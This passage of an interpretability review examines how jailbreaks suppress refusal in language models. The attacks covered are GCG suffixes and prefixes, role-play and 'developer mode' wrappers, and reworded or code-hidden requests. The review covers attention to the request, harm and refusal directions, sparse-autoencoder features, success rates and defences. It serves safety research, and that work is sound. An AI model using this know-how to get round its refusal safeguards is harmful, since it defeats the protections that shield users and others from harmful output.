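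When Yin and colleagues pushed the output of just eight of these heads against refusal, with no attack text in the prompt, the success rate of harmful requests rose from about 0% to 95.0% in Llama-3 and 81.6% in Llama-2. Doing the same to about 20 random heads gave only 4.0% and 10.2%. Changing a few heads' outputs is therefore enough to stop refusal, but Yin and colleagues do not claim that real attacks work only this way. The missing test is to restore those heads to their normal outputs during a successful attack and see whether the model refuses again.

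These heads also come well before layer 20, where Ben-Tov and colleagues report the correlation between dominance and universality. Yin and colleagues searched for them only up to the layers that the refusal directions came from, which were layer 12 in Llama-3 and layer 14 in Llama-2. An early change could lead later heads to attend to the suffix, or suffixes could act separately at both depths. Patching the early heads and then measuring dominance in later layers of the same model could help distinguish these possibilities.

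### Prefixes that leave attention on the request

Eddoubi and colleagues found working attacks in which the request keeps most of the attention, which directly challenges the idea that attacks have to take it away. They found these attacks by running the GCG search on strings placed before the request. In Llama-2-7B, these prefixes succeeded on 35% of requests, compared with 40% for suffixes. In Qwen2.5-7B, they succeeded on 60%, compared with 45% for suffixes.

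Eddoubi and colleagues concluded that the link between attention and a successful attack depends on the adversarial string's position. When the string was a suffix, its tokens received more attention in the later layers, in line with earlier research. Attention stayed mostly on the request in most layers when the string was a prefix, although the model complied. The prefix received more attention in some earlier layers, but this didn't account for the difference in every case. The trend was the same in all five models they tested.

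This result limits what one can infer from an attention plot, but it doesn't contradict the hijacking result for suffixes. The studies also measured different things:

| Study | Attention from | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | last position | total weight on the request, relative to the request alone |
| Ben-Tov and colleagues | last position | weight and content together, as a share of the attention output |
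| Yin and colleagues | last position | weight and content together, along the refusal direction |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | tokens of the reply | average weight per token |

Comparing average attention per token can give the opposite result from comparing total attention. Suppose a prefix has 20 tokens and a total weight of 0.4, while a request has 10 tokens and a total weight of 0.3. The prefix receives more attention in total, but the request receives more per token, an average of 0.03 compared with 0.02 for the prefix.

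Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention from the reply. A model writing instructions for forging a passport has to keep drawing on the words "forge" and "passport" to stay on topic, so complying requires high attention to the request. That attention is weak evidence about the last position of the prompt, where the model's output determines whether the reply begins with "Sorry" or "Sure". Distance may also contribute, since a suffix is closer to the reply than a prefix is. Testing neutral text of the same length at either end would show how much of the difference comes from position alone.

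This is compatible with Hu and colleagues' finding that attention to the request also falls in many-shot attacks, where all the added text comes first. The attention rate compares the request's share of attention with its own earlier share, while the other measure compares it with the adversarial string's share. If a request had 0.6 of the attention by itself and has 0.3 with a prefix that takes 0.2, its attention rate is 0.5 because it has lost half its attention, but it still has more than the prefix.

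These differences in measurement might explain the whole disagreement, but prefixes and suffixes may also work differently. Unlike a suffix, a prefix can change the activations at the request tokens. It could weaken the harmful content there before attention carries it to the last position, without needing to draw attention away from the request.

With the earlier numbers, a neutral suffix that takes 60% of a head's attention reduces its output along the refusal direction from 2 to 0.8. Suppose a neutral prefix takes only 10% but changes the request's activations so that $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4. The output is then $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$, lower than with the suffix, although the request keeps 90% of the head's attention.

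This explanation is an inference from the architecture. Eddoubi and colleagues did not test it, though they suggest adding measurements of internal mechanisms, such as refusal directions, to the study of attention. One test would copy the activations at the request tokens from a run where the prefix succeeded into a run with a neutral prefix of the same length. If the model then complied, the prefix must have acted at least partly by changing those activations. A second test would block attention from the request tokens to the prefix but still let the template tokens attend to it. If the attack still worked, the prefix would have to be acting directly on the template tokens or the reply, and its dominance at the last position would be worth measuring even though most of the attention stays on the request.

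## Does the model still represent the request as harmful?

Arditi and colleagues found that a suffix lowered the similarity between the activation at the last token position and the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request. *Representation Engineering* (2023) had earlier reported that a suffix left the model's representation of harm almost intact. These results conflict if the refusal direction represents harm, as Yu and colleagues interpret it. They describe attacks as making harmful requests look benign to the model. The other possibility is that the model still represents the request as harmful, but this representation no longer triggers a refusal.

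A suffix cannot change the activations at the request tokens, so any harm signal there survives. It is unclear what the activations represent from the suffix onwards, especially at the template tokens.

### What the original experiment read

The experiment in *Representation Engineering* ran Vicuna-13B on 64 harmful instructions from AdvBench (the set of requests published with GCG) and 64 harmless ones from real chatbot conversations. The researchers recorded the activation at the last position, just after the template's "ASSISTANT:". They paired each harmful instruction with a harmless one, took the difference between their activations, and found the direction along which these differences varied most. An instruction's score is the dot product of its activation with this direction. On new instructions, the scores separated harmful from harmless with over 90% accuracy.

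They then added a single GCG suffix that defeats Vicuna's refusals in the vast majority of cases. Accuracy stayed above 90%.

Arditi and colleagues also read the last position, so a difference in position can't explain the conflict. A difference in comparison can. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests that carried a suffix with harmless requests that did not. The accuracy figure instead concerns how well the scores separate harmful from harmless instructions under attack. Suppose the average scores were these:

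| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| without suffix | 10 | 2 |
| with suffix | 3 | −4 |

This invented example shows how both findings can be true. A harmful request with a suffix scores 3, close to the 2 of a plain harmless request, but still 7 points more than a harmless request with the same suffix. Accuracy would fall to about 50% with a fixed cut-off of 6, but it would stay high if the researchers picked the higher-scoring request in each pair, as they do when testing directions for probability and risk.

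*Representation Engineering* also tested whether that difference can affect the reply. With the suffix, Vicuna refused 16% of harmful instructions and followed 98% of harmless ones. After the researchers added the harm direction to the activations, it refused 81% of the harmful instructions and followed 92% of the harmless ones. Since they added the same vector every time, something else in the activations must have made Vicuna respond differently to the two kinds of instruction. This assumes that the harmless instructions also had the suffix, which seems likely because Vicuna followed 98% of them in this test but 94% in the test without an attack.

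A more elaborate version pushed each activation further towards the side it was already on, harmful or harmless. The results, 83% and 92%, were almost the same as with a constant push, so using the sign of the score added little. The experiment shows that the model can still act on the difference between harmful and harmless requests when researchers intervene, but not that this difference affects the reply in an ordinary attack.

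### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, propose that harm and refusal have separate representations, which are clearest at different tokens. They compare the last token of the user's instruction with the last position. They began by deleting the template tokens that follow the instruction and measuring how often three models refused harmful requests from AdvBench:

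| Model | Refusals with these tokens | Refusals without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 98.0% | 81.3% |

The template tokens clearly help produce refusals, which fits Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that suffixes act mainly through these tokens. But all three models still refused most requests without the tokens, so refusal can't arise only there. An incomplete template is also an unfamiliar format, which may itself weaken refusal.

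The next experiment asked whether activations at each position group by harm or by refusal. In every layer, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused and of harmless requests that it answered. For an activation $h$, they computed

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful, refused}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless, accepted}}),$$

which is positive if $h$ is closer to the harmful, refused group. These two groups differ in both harm and refusal, so comparing them alone can't separate the two properties. The informative cases are harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. Llama 3, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle options", a trading strategy.

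At the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the harmful group, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless group. At the last position, the requests grouped by whether the model refused them. The researchers also tested the neighbouring tokens, but the last instruction token was the only one where both kinds of request grouped by harmfulness in all three models.

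The refused harmless requests are the stronger part of this evidence. They contain words such as "kill" and "strangle", so a measure that responded only to alarming words would have put them in the harmful group.

The other half uses harmful requests that may not be comparable across the two positions. With the full template, the models refuse almost everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, so Zhao and colleagues added SORRY-Bench, a broader collection that includes some kinds of request the models often answer. For the last instruction token, they could use requests that the models answered only when the template tokens were missing. The harmful requests at that position may therefore be more blatant than those at the last position, which would explain some of the reversal.

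### Steering that produces opposite answers

Zhao and colleagues define the harmfulness direction as the difference between the model's average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the last instruction token. They calculate a refusal direction the same way, but from refused and accepted requests at the last position. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two directions is only about 0.1.

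Adding either direction to harmless requests can make a model refuse. In Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, each in its best layer. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals. Since both directions can cause refusals, this test can't show whether they represent different things.

The reply-inversion task distinguishes between a model seeing a request as harmful and being inclined to refuse it. After the request, the researchers ask whether the prompt could cause harm, and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A harmless request should get a "No", a word that also fits a refusal. Steering that makes the request seem harmful should change the answer to "Certainly", while steering that only makes the model more inclined to refuse should leave it as "No".

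| Steering on a harmless request | Reply to the request alone | Reply when the question follows |
|---|---|---|
| none | an answer | "No" |
| towards harmfulness | more refusals | shifts to "Certainly" |
| towards refusal | more refusals | mostly stays "No" |

Subtracting the directions from harmful requests gave a matching result. Without steering, the model answered "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

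This is stronger evidence than the clustering because the researchers changed the activations and the two directions had opposite effects. If the harmfulness direction were a weaker form of the refusal direction, it should have kept the answer at "No". If it were a general push towards agreement, it should not have made the models refuse plain requests.

Zhao and colleagues applied the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but they applied the refusal direction to every input token because it had almost no effect when applied to the instruction alone. To partly address this difference, they calculated directions between harmful and harmless requests at several token positions and applied each one before the question. The direction from the last instruction token changed the most answers in both Qwen2 and Llama 3.

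Using a single harmfulness direction is also a simplification. In Qwen2, the direction for requests about hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other categories of harm, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. When the researchers subtracted this direction from requests in its own category, the model answered "No" to all of them. It answered "No" to 32% when they subtracted the direction for political campaigning instead, and to 52% when they subtracted the average over all categories. A request may therefore score low along an average direction because that direction covers its kind of harm poorly.

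### Suffixes, handwritten templates and persuasion

To study jailbreaks, Zhao and colleagues averaged $s(h)$ over all layers at two positions. They call the average at the last instruction token the model's belief about harm, and the average at the last position its belief about refusal. The refusal score was generally negative for GCG suffixes and for handwritten templates, such as a role-play with a slot for the request, but the harm score remained high in some of these cases. Persuasive rewording sometimes brought the harm score below zero, which is less surprising because it replaces the words of the request.

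Their detector, Latent Guard, flags a prompt when the harm score is positive, so its results on successful attacks also show how often that was the case:

| Model | GCG suffix | Handwritten template | Persuasive rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3 | 91.0% | 100.0% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2 | 100.0% | 53.5% | 75.0% |

Suffixes were the only method that left the score positive in nearly every case in all three models. The conference slides for *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* claim more broadly that models identify jailbroken prompts as harmful but decide not to refuse them. The paper claims this only for certain methods, and the results for persuasion support that narrower claim.

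The meaning of the suffix column depends on which token counts as the last one of the instruction. If it is the last token of the request, before the suffix, the harm score has to be the same as for the plain request, so the result is trivial. If it is the last token of the suffix, the suffix could have changed the activation, so a positive score is informative.

Zhao and colleagues don't say which token they used for prompts with suffixes, but it was probably the last suffix token, because their chat templates put everything the user types in the instruction slot and their example of a jailbreak prompt includes the suffix. If so, information about harm passes from the request to the end of the suffix, just before the template begins. This suggests that the suffix doesn't simply erase that information.

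It also means that the score comes from a token of gibberish, although the averages in the formula come from the ends of ordinary requests. The suffix could push the score up or down by itself. With $\hat\mu_H$ and $\hat\mu_B$ as the harmful and harmless averages, each scaled to length one, the score is

$$s(h) = \frac{h \cdot (\hat\mu_H - \hat\mu_B)}{\lVert h \rVert}.$$

Suppose that a suffix adds roughly the same vector $g$ to the activation whatever the request is. The numerator then changes by $g \cdot (\hat\mu_H - \hat\mu_B)$ for harmful and harmless requests alike. Two invented cases show why this matters:

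| Request | Score without suffix | Score with suffix, case A | Score with suffix, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | +0.20 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| harmless | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.12 |

The score still depends on the request in case A, whereas in case B the suffix makes almost every request look harmful, so a positive score is little evidence about the request itself. Harmful requests score +0.15 in both cases, so the cases can be distinguished only by testing harmless requests with the same suffix, which Zhao and colleagues don't report doing. Case B is plausible because GCG selects tokens to produce harmful answers, and the suffix in their example contains several readable English words.

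The accuracy test in *Representation Engineering* comes closer to this control, since it measures whether harmful and harmless instructions remain distinguishable under attack. But it covers one suffix in one model, and it uses the last position instead of the end of the suffix.

### Both directions across layers and into the reply

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) tracks harmfulness and refusal through the model's layers and into its reply. It mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and takes the harmfulness and refusal directions for the prompt from the same positions as Zhao and colleagues.

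In Llama, the cosine similarity between the harm and refusal directions peaks around layer 12 and is lowest in layers 20 to 28. In Qwen, it stays between 0.05 and 0.17 in most layers. Harm and refusal are therefore easier to tell apart at some depths than at others, and an average over all layers, such as Zhao and colleagues' score, can hide this difference.

*HARC* has no result for suffixes. Chua and colleagues left out GCG on the grounds that Arditi and colleagues had already analysed it, although that analysis measured only the refusal direction. Their three attacks had very different effects in layer 27 of Llama:

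| Attack | Harmfulness at end of instruction | Refusal at last position |
|---|---|---|
| DAN (the model plays an unrestricted persona) | high | suppressed |
| PAIR (another model rewords the request) | below zero | active |
| CodeAttack (the request is hidden in code) | close to harmless requests | close to harmless requests |

The PAIR prompts are ones that succeeded, so the model complied even though the refusal direction was active. This doesn't fit *HARC*'s conclusion elsewhere that successful attacks suppress that direction. A reading at the last position in one layer is evidently not enough to predict the reply, and the same caution applies to readings taken with a suffix.

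Chua and colleagues calculated new directions for the reply from activations averaged over its first 32 tokens. The harmfulness direction was the activations for harmful answers minus those for harmless answers, and the refusal direction was the activations for refusals minus those for harmful answers. They obtained the harmful answers by ablating the original refusal direction. Under DAN and PAIR, activations during the reply resembled those for plain harmful requests, even though PAIR prompts had scored below zero on harm. Activations for CodeAttack replies fell between the harmless and harmful groups. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model detects harmful content while writing it, even if it didn't detect harm in the request.

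The signal may simply reflect the harmful text in the reply. Once the reply has begun, that text is part of the model's input, and a direction that separates harmful from harmless text should respond to it whoever wrote it. Running the same answer through the model as a quotation in a user's message would show whether the signal depends on the model having written the answer. The readings may also overstate the signal, because Chua and colleagues took each attack's value at the token where it peaked.

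Their training method is a more practical test. It teaches the model to activate harmfulness and refusal together on harmful requests, both in the prompt and in the reply. The average success rate of four attacks fell from 43.0% to 9.2% in Llama and from 63.2% to 13.3% in Qwen. Ordinary refusal training on the same data lowered it to 15.7% and 25.7%, so activating the two together accounts for only part of the improvement. With CodeAttack, which leaves little harm signal to build on, the rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0% in Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% in Qwen. We would expect this if the method works by connecting refusal to an existing harm signal. It is untested whether suffixes leave enough of that signal for the method to work.

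### Does the model "know" and comply anyway?

Researchers may be able to decode a harm signal from a model that complies with a suffixed request. That isn't enough to support the claim that the model knows the request is harmful, because the model may never use the signal. *Representation Engineering* gives an example using a different concept, how pleasant or unpleasant a situation is. Logistic regression found the direction that classified situations most accurately, but strengthening or suppressing it hardly changed the model's behaviour.

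On plain requests, the harmfulness direction passes this test, since steering along it changes the model's answer to a question about harm. Its contribution to refusal is less clear, because adding it to harmless requests in Llama 2 and Qwen2 often failed to cause a refusal. In those models, a strong harm signal may not be enough for refusal even without an attack, so a high harm score in a successful attack doesn't show that the model complied despite a signal that would normally make it refuse.

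Fine-tuning gives clearer evidence that a model can comply with a request it still represents as harmful, because the prompts contain no gibberish. Zhao and colleagues trained models on between 50 and 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but their harm scores, measured from activations at the end of the instruction, barely changed. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights and a suffix does not, so they may disrupt the link between representing harm and refusing at different points in the model.

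*From Stories to Features* (2026) found that GCG suffixes shift activations at the last position before the reply towards concepts such as generating harmful content. This fits poorly with the idea that the suffix makes the whole prompt look innocent. But the concept describes what the model is about to write, so the shift may reflect the coming compliance more than any assessment of the request.

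The evidence suggests that, at least in Vicuna with one suffix, the refusal signal at the last token position falls sharply while activations still differ between harmful and harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues' scores suggest the same in three more models, though the missing control limits that evidence.

Reply inversion could test whether the harmfulness direction still represents harmfulness after a gibberish suffix. Researchers would add the question about harm after a harmful request and its suffix, then repeat this with a harmless request and the same suffix. If the model still answered "Certainly" to one and "No" to the other, and steering along the direction still changed these answers, the direction would be valid for prompts with that suffix. Adding the question would change the prompt and might stop the attack from working, so the test would show whether the model can identify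 the request as harmful when asked, but not what information it used when it complied.

Researchers would have to intervene in a successful attack to test whether the model uses the harm signal. They could raise the signal at the end of the suffix to its level in the plain request. If the model then refused, the suffix had weakened the signal too much. If it still complied, the suffix must disrupt a later step, between that token and the refusal. They could also remove the remaining harm signal from the suffix and template tokens. If the reply stayed the same, the signal there had no effect on it. If warnings disappeared from the reply, the model had been using the signal, though not to refuse.

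## Which features and neurons does a suffix switch on or off?

Researchers chose the refusal and harmfulness directions in advance because they expected attacks to affect them. A suffix may also change things that nobody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) let researchers list the features that an attack changes most. The results seem to conflict. In one study, suffixes activated a shared set of features, while in two others, jailbreaks mostly weakened features that were active without the jailbreak.

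### Whether suffixes share features

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that suffixes made for different models converge on the same features. They ran GCG suffixes through three models with an SAE and listed the most active features for each suffix, between 78 and 135 depending on the model. They did the same for suffixes from BEAST, a search that doesn't use gradients. To compare two lists $A$ and $B$, they used the Jaccard index, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

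$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose the top five features are 2, 5, 11, 17 and 40 for one suffix and 5, 17, 23, 31 and 58 for another. The two lists share features 5 and 17 and contain eight distinct features in total, so $J = 2/8 = 0.25$.

The average Jaccard index was 0.36 between suffixes, but only 0.09 between suffixes and random text. For lists of equal length, a Jaccard index of $J$ means that the lists share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their features. Two suffixes therefore share about 53% of their top features, and a suffix and a random text share about 17%. Even 17% is far above chance, because two random lists of 79 features from the 65,000 in the Llama SAE would usually have none in common. Some features presumably respond to almost any text.

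Saiyed and colleagues conclude that suffixes converge on a shared set of features and that this explains why they transfer between models. However, their appendix also compares random texts with each other, and these have an average overlap of 0.33. The results for GCG are:

| Model | Suffix and suffix | Random and random | Suffix and random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
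| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

Llama is the only model in which suffixes are noticeably more similar to each other than random texts are; in Gemma and Mistral, they are no more similar. The low figures in the last column show that suffixes and random texts activate different features, but two ordinary kinds of text, such as recipes and contracts, would also activate different features.

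If the random text consists of readable passages, its low overlap with the suffixes may only reflect that GCG strings are unreadable. Suppose every unreadable string activates the same five features for broken text, plus five of its own. Any two suffixes then have an overlap of $5/15 = 0.33$, and a string of random tokens would have the same overlap with each of them. Comparing suffixes with strings of random tokens, as Arditi and colleagues did, would control for this. Researchers would also need failed suffixes to control for traits shared by everything a search produces, such as a preference for certain kinds of token.

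In tests on six models, GCG suffixes had a median success rate of 55% on the model they were made for but only 8.75% on other models. If suffixes made for different models share half of their top features in Llama, and most of them still fail on Llama, the shared features alone don't seem to be enough to make a suffix work there.

Saiyed and colleagues also excluded special tokens from this analysis, which include many of the template tokens. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that suffixes act mostly through the template tokens, so the overlap may leave out the features that matter most for the reply.

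### What happens when an SAE replaces the activation

Saiyed and colleagues also replaced every activation in one layer of each model with an SAE's reconstruction of it, and tested whether suffixes still worked. The median success rate of GCG fell from 55% to 19%, and that of BEAST from 19% to 10%.

The paper gives two different sources for the suffixes behind the 19% figure. One caption says they came from a new search with the SAE in place, and another says they came from the original model. The results for individual models fit the first description better, with a median of 20% for new suffixes and 14% for the original ones.

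| Model | Request alone | Request alone, with SAE | Original suffix | Original suffix, with SAE | New suffix, with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 13.8% | 8.3% | 53.2% | 7.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma 9B | 29.6% | 1.8% | 77.3% | 9.2% | 38.1% |
| Gemma 27B | 52.8% | 33.5% | 74.8% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| Llama 8B | 18.8% | 26.1% | 49.5% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
| Llama 70B | 21.6% | 10.1% | 43.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
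| Mistral 7B | 48.6% | 16.1% | 53.2% | 9.6% | 16.1% |

The SAE also reduced harmful answers to requests without a suffix, from an average of 30.9% to 16.0%. Some of the drop therefore has nothing to do with suffixes. In Mistral, the original suffixes raised the success rate by less than five points, so most of the fall from 53.2% to 9.6% must come from a general effect on the model. The SAE may have made Mistral refuse more often, or made its answers too poor for the judge to count as harmful.

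The insertion test is evidence against the idea that suffixes work through the features on the lists. The test keeps the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and discards the error $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$. If the original suffixes worked only through features that the SAE captures, the attacks should still work, because the reconstruction keeps those features. Suppose a suffix lowers an activation's refusal component by 3, with 1 coming from the features and 2 from the error. With the SAE in place, the component falls by only 1, and the model may refuse again.

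Results for SAEs of different sparsity fit this explanation. In Gemma 9B, the original suffixes succeeded 0.9% of the time with an SAE that uses about 11 features per token and 21.2% of the time with one that uses about 310. An SAE with more active features usually makes a more accurate copy of the model's activations, so more of the suffix's effect can pass through it. Even with about 310 features, the success rate was far below the 77.3% without an SAE.

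Alternatively, optimised suffixes may be so fragile that any disturbance breaks them. Adding a random vector of the same length as $\varepsilon$ would test this. If the attacks still worked with the random vector but failed with the SAE, the discarded error must contain something they depend on. To test a named feature, researchers would have to remove only that feature and leave the error in place.

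### Features that weaken during a jailbreak

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* comes closer to this, because it intervenes on a small set of features before it studies any attack. In each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers took the ten features whose directions were closest to the refusal direction. From all the layers combined, they then used attribution patching to pick the 20 features that had the most effect on the first word of a refusal. When they multiplied the activations of these features by a negative number, the models answered harmful requests.

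This shows that the features matter as a group. But the intervention does more than switch them off, because it gives them negative values, which SAE features never have in an ordinary run.

The researchers then repeated the search for seven categories of harm. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category, and the researchers called these refusal features. They called the rest harm features. Applying the same kind of negative scaling to the harm features lowered the activation of the refusal features at the template tokens by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Scaling random sets with 100 times as many features lowered it by only 5% and 19%. Harm features therefore seem to help activate the refusal features, which then affect the reply.

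The suffixes in this study are readable and present the request as fiction or satire. A full suffix lowered the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. The researchers also added a suffix one token at a time. In one Gemma example, the refusal features dropped sharply at the word "fictional", and suppressing the harm features after that made little further difference.

According to the paper, this suggests that certain suffix tokens affect the refusal features in much the same way as suppressing the harm features does. However, part of the pattern follows from arithmetic, because once a suffix has lowered a feature by 72%, the feature can fall by only another 28% of its original value.

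These suffixes also have an ordinary meaning that could explain the effect, since asking for fiction changes the request. GCG strings might still weaken the same features, because the researchers chose features close to the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues found that a GCG suffix suppresses that direction in a small Qwen model, but nobody has confirmed that it weakens the individual features.

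The study has a better comparison of successes and failures for a different attack, in which the harmful request is reworded to look innocent. The researchers used GPT-4o to turn each reworded prompt back into a plain one, and measured how much lower the features were in the reworded version:

| Model | Refusal features, attack succeeds | Refusal features, attack fails | Harm features, attack succeeds | Harm features, attack fails |
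|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 73% | 18% | 49% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 10% | 10% | 5% |

Refusal features drop more when an attack succeeds, which is not very surprising, since the researchers selected them for their effect on refusal. The harm features are more informative. They barely changed in Llama, even when it complied, but fell by half in Gemma. Whether a jailbreak preserves the model's representation of harm may therefore depend on the model as well as the attack.

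### Twenty-five features that all weaken

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, looked for any feature that changes when a jailbreak surrounds a request, whether or not it relates to refusal, so that they could reverse the change. They used five handwritten wrappers, most of which ask the model to play a villain or act as if it were in a "developer mode" without rules. They averaged each feature's activation over the request's tokens, with and without the wrapper, and ranked the features by how consistently they changed.

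In Llama-3.1-8B, all of the top 25 features weakened when a wrapper was present, and 19 never fired on the request tokens. The top feature's average activation fell from 11.9 to 2.7. Assogba and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks often work by suppressing features that the original request activates, rather than by introducing new ones.

This can't be how an appended suffix works in a chat model, because a suffix leaves the activations at the request tokens unchanged. If Assogba and colleagues had included GCG suffixes, every difference would have been zero.

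Even for wrappers, the method may favour features that weaken. To exclude the effects of formatting, Assogba and colleagues discarded any feature that changed in more than 95% of examples. This would remove a feature that all five wrappers switch on whatever the request, but keep one that responds to the subject of the request, because it would change in fewer examples. The SAE for Llama also keeps a fixed number of features active at each token, so when some switch off, others have to switch on.

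Most of the descriptions are hard to connect with jailbreaks. The top feature responds to text about free speech and freedom of assembly, which seems relevant, but others near the top supposedly respond to musicians, healthy drinks and Java code. The researchers found that many of the passages that activate the musician feature mention danger, harm or other sensitive subjects, so its description may be wrong.

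Assogba and colleagues tested the selected features by shifting them back towards their values for the plain request. They measured safety on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher scores mean less harmful answers, and allowed no measure of general usefulness to fall by more than ten points. Within that limit, the safety score rose from 67.5 to 74.1 in Llama and from 53.3 to 70.4 in Qwen2.5-7B. Adding a plain difference in mean activations instead gave scores of 67.4 in Llama and 57.3 in Qwen. In Gemma-2-9B, the two methods gave almost the same result.

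So the selected features contain something useful, but the test says little about any one of them. If $S$ is the set of selected features, $\Delta_k$ the average change in feature $k$, $d_k$ its direction and $\alpha$ the strength, the intervention amounts to

$$x' = x + \alpha \sum_{k \in S} \Delta_k\, d_k.$$

The sum is the same vector for every token and prompt, whether or not the features are active. Assogba and colleagues show that they can calculate it once and then do without the SAE. A strong defence often needed tens or hundreds of features, so the vector could work well even if most of the features' descriptions were wrong.

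Assogba and colleagues' results also help explain the insertion test. After changing the features, they add the reconstruction error back, while Saiyed and colleagues discard it. Across 13 SAEs, Assogba and colleagues found no consistent link between sparsity and how well the defence worked. Sparsity had a large effect only in the insertion test, which discarded the error. The two studies differ in other ways, but the contrast supports the view that discarding the error broke many of the suffixes.

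The features from five wrappers also helped against attacks of other kinds, including prompts that another model reworded. These attacks may still change different features, because one vector that pushes towards refusal could counter many attacks that weaken refusal in different ways. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) examined 10,800 attempts with 35 attack methods. Probes accurately distinguished successful from unsuccessful attempts, but did poorly on methods missing from their training data.

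### Why added and removed features need not conflict

The studies looked at different parts of the prompt:

| Study | Attack | Tokens | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saiyed and colleagues | GCG and BEAST suffixes | prompt without special tokens | suffixes share active features |
| *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* | readable suffixes | template tokens | refusal features weaken |
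| Assogba and colleagues | handwritten wrappers | request tokens | features of the request weaken |

The suffix tokens don't exist in the plain prompt, so every feature active on them is an addition. The template tokens are in both prompts, so features there can become stronger or weaker.

A suffix could activate features at its own tokens that weaken the refusal features at the template tokens, with attention carrying the effect. The refusal features could also weaken just because the request receives less attention, in which case the features at the suffix tokens would matter much less. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by removing the shared features at the suffix tokens, keeping the attention weights fixed, and checking whether the refusal features recover.

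An SAE can also make one change look like two. Suppose an activation moves from +4 to −4 along a single direction. Because feature values can't be negative, the SAE may represent the positive side with one feature and the negative side with another. The list of changes would then show one feature switching off and another switching on.

### Concept vectors from pairs of stories

*From Stories to Features* (2026) avoids this problem by giving each direction two named ends. The researchers wrote short descriptions of 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as admitting an error and hiding it. For each pair of opposites, language models wrote 1,000 pairs of stories. The stories in each pair share a setting, but one shows the concept and the other shows its opposite. A concept vector is the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of stories. An activation's cosine with this vector is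 positive if it leans towards the concept and negative if it leans towards the opposite.

Stories about opposite behaviour tend to use different words. "Sorry" appears in 39 of 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none about hiding one, so the vector might only detect apologies. To check, the researchers took ten pairs, replaced the 30 most typical words of each side with neutral ones such as "thing", and recalculated the vectors. Eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.94 with the original, and the lowest was 0.78.

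The vectors also work well on text that wasn't written for the study. For every pair and every model, the researchers found at least one passage in real conversations or web pages that a separate language model classified as expressing the concept. Adding a vector to a model's activations usually pushed its answers to ordinary prompts towards the concept.

The researchers then made GCG suffixes for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and compared activations at the last position with and without them. The activations shifted towards generating harmful content, but also towards disclosing secrets, pursuing a substitute for the real goal, and gaming a preference model, which means pleasing the model that scores the answers instead of doing the task well. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards "ciphered-request fulfilment".

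This label combines two ideas, a cipher and the decision to comply, so a suffix that makes Qwen comply could shift this vector even if Qwen doesn't treat the gibberish as a coded message. It would help to check whether random strings of the same length cause the same shift, which would mean the vector responds to unreadable text, and whether plain requests that Qwen answers cause it, which would mean the vector responds to compliance.

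The way the researchers chose the labels is another reason for caution. They listed the vectors with the largest shift in any layer, and some of the 1,036 vectors would make that list however small the shifts were. In their other experiments, they rescaled each vector's values because some vary much more than others. Here they compared raw cosines, so vectors whose values vary a lot were more likely to reach the top of the list.

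### One shift can move many labels

Many of the concept vectors overlap. The vector for warmth, for example, has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the one for empathy. Six directions that many vectors share account for 64% of the variation in Qwen's whole set. The most important of these generally separates good from bad, and accounts for about 23% of the variation in each of the three models.

A suffix that moved an activation only along this direction would change hundreds of labels at once. If $u$ is the shared direction, with length one, and the suffix adds $\delta u$ to the activation, the projection onto a concept vector $v_k$ changes by

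$$\delta \cos(v_k, u).$$

In Llama, this cosine is 0.90 for earning versus breaking trust, 0.87 for collaboration versus sabotage, and −0.80 for exploitation versus mutual respect. With $\delta = -1$, the projections would change by −0.90, −0.87 and +0.80, so the list would show shifts towards broken trust, sabotage and exploitation even though the suffix had changed only one thing. The paper warns that a high reading for a vector may come from a related direction.

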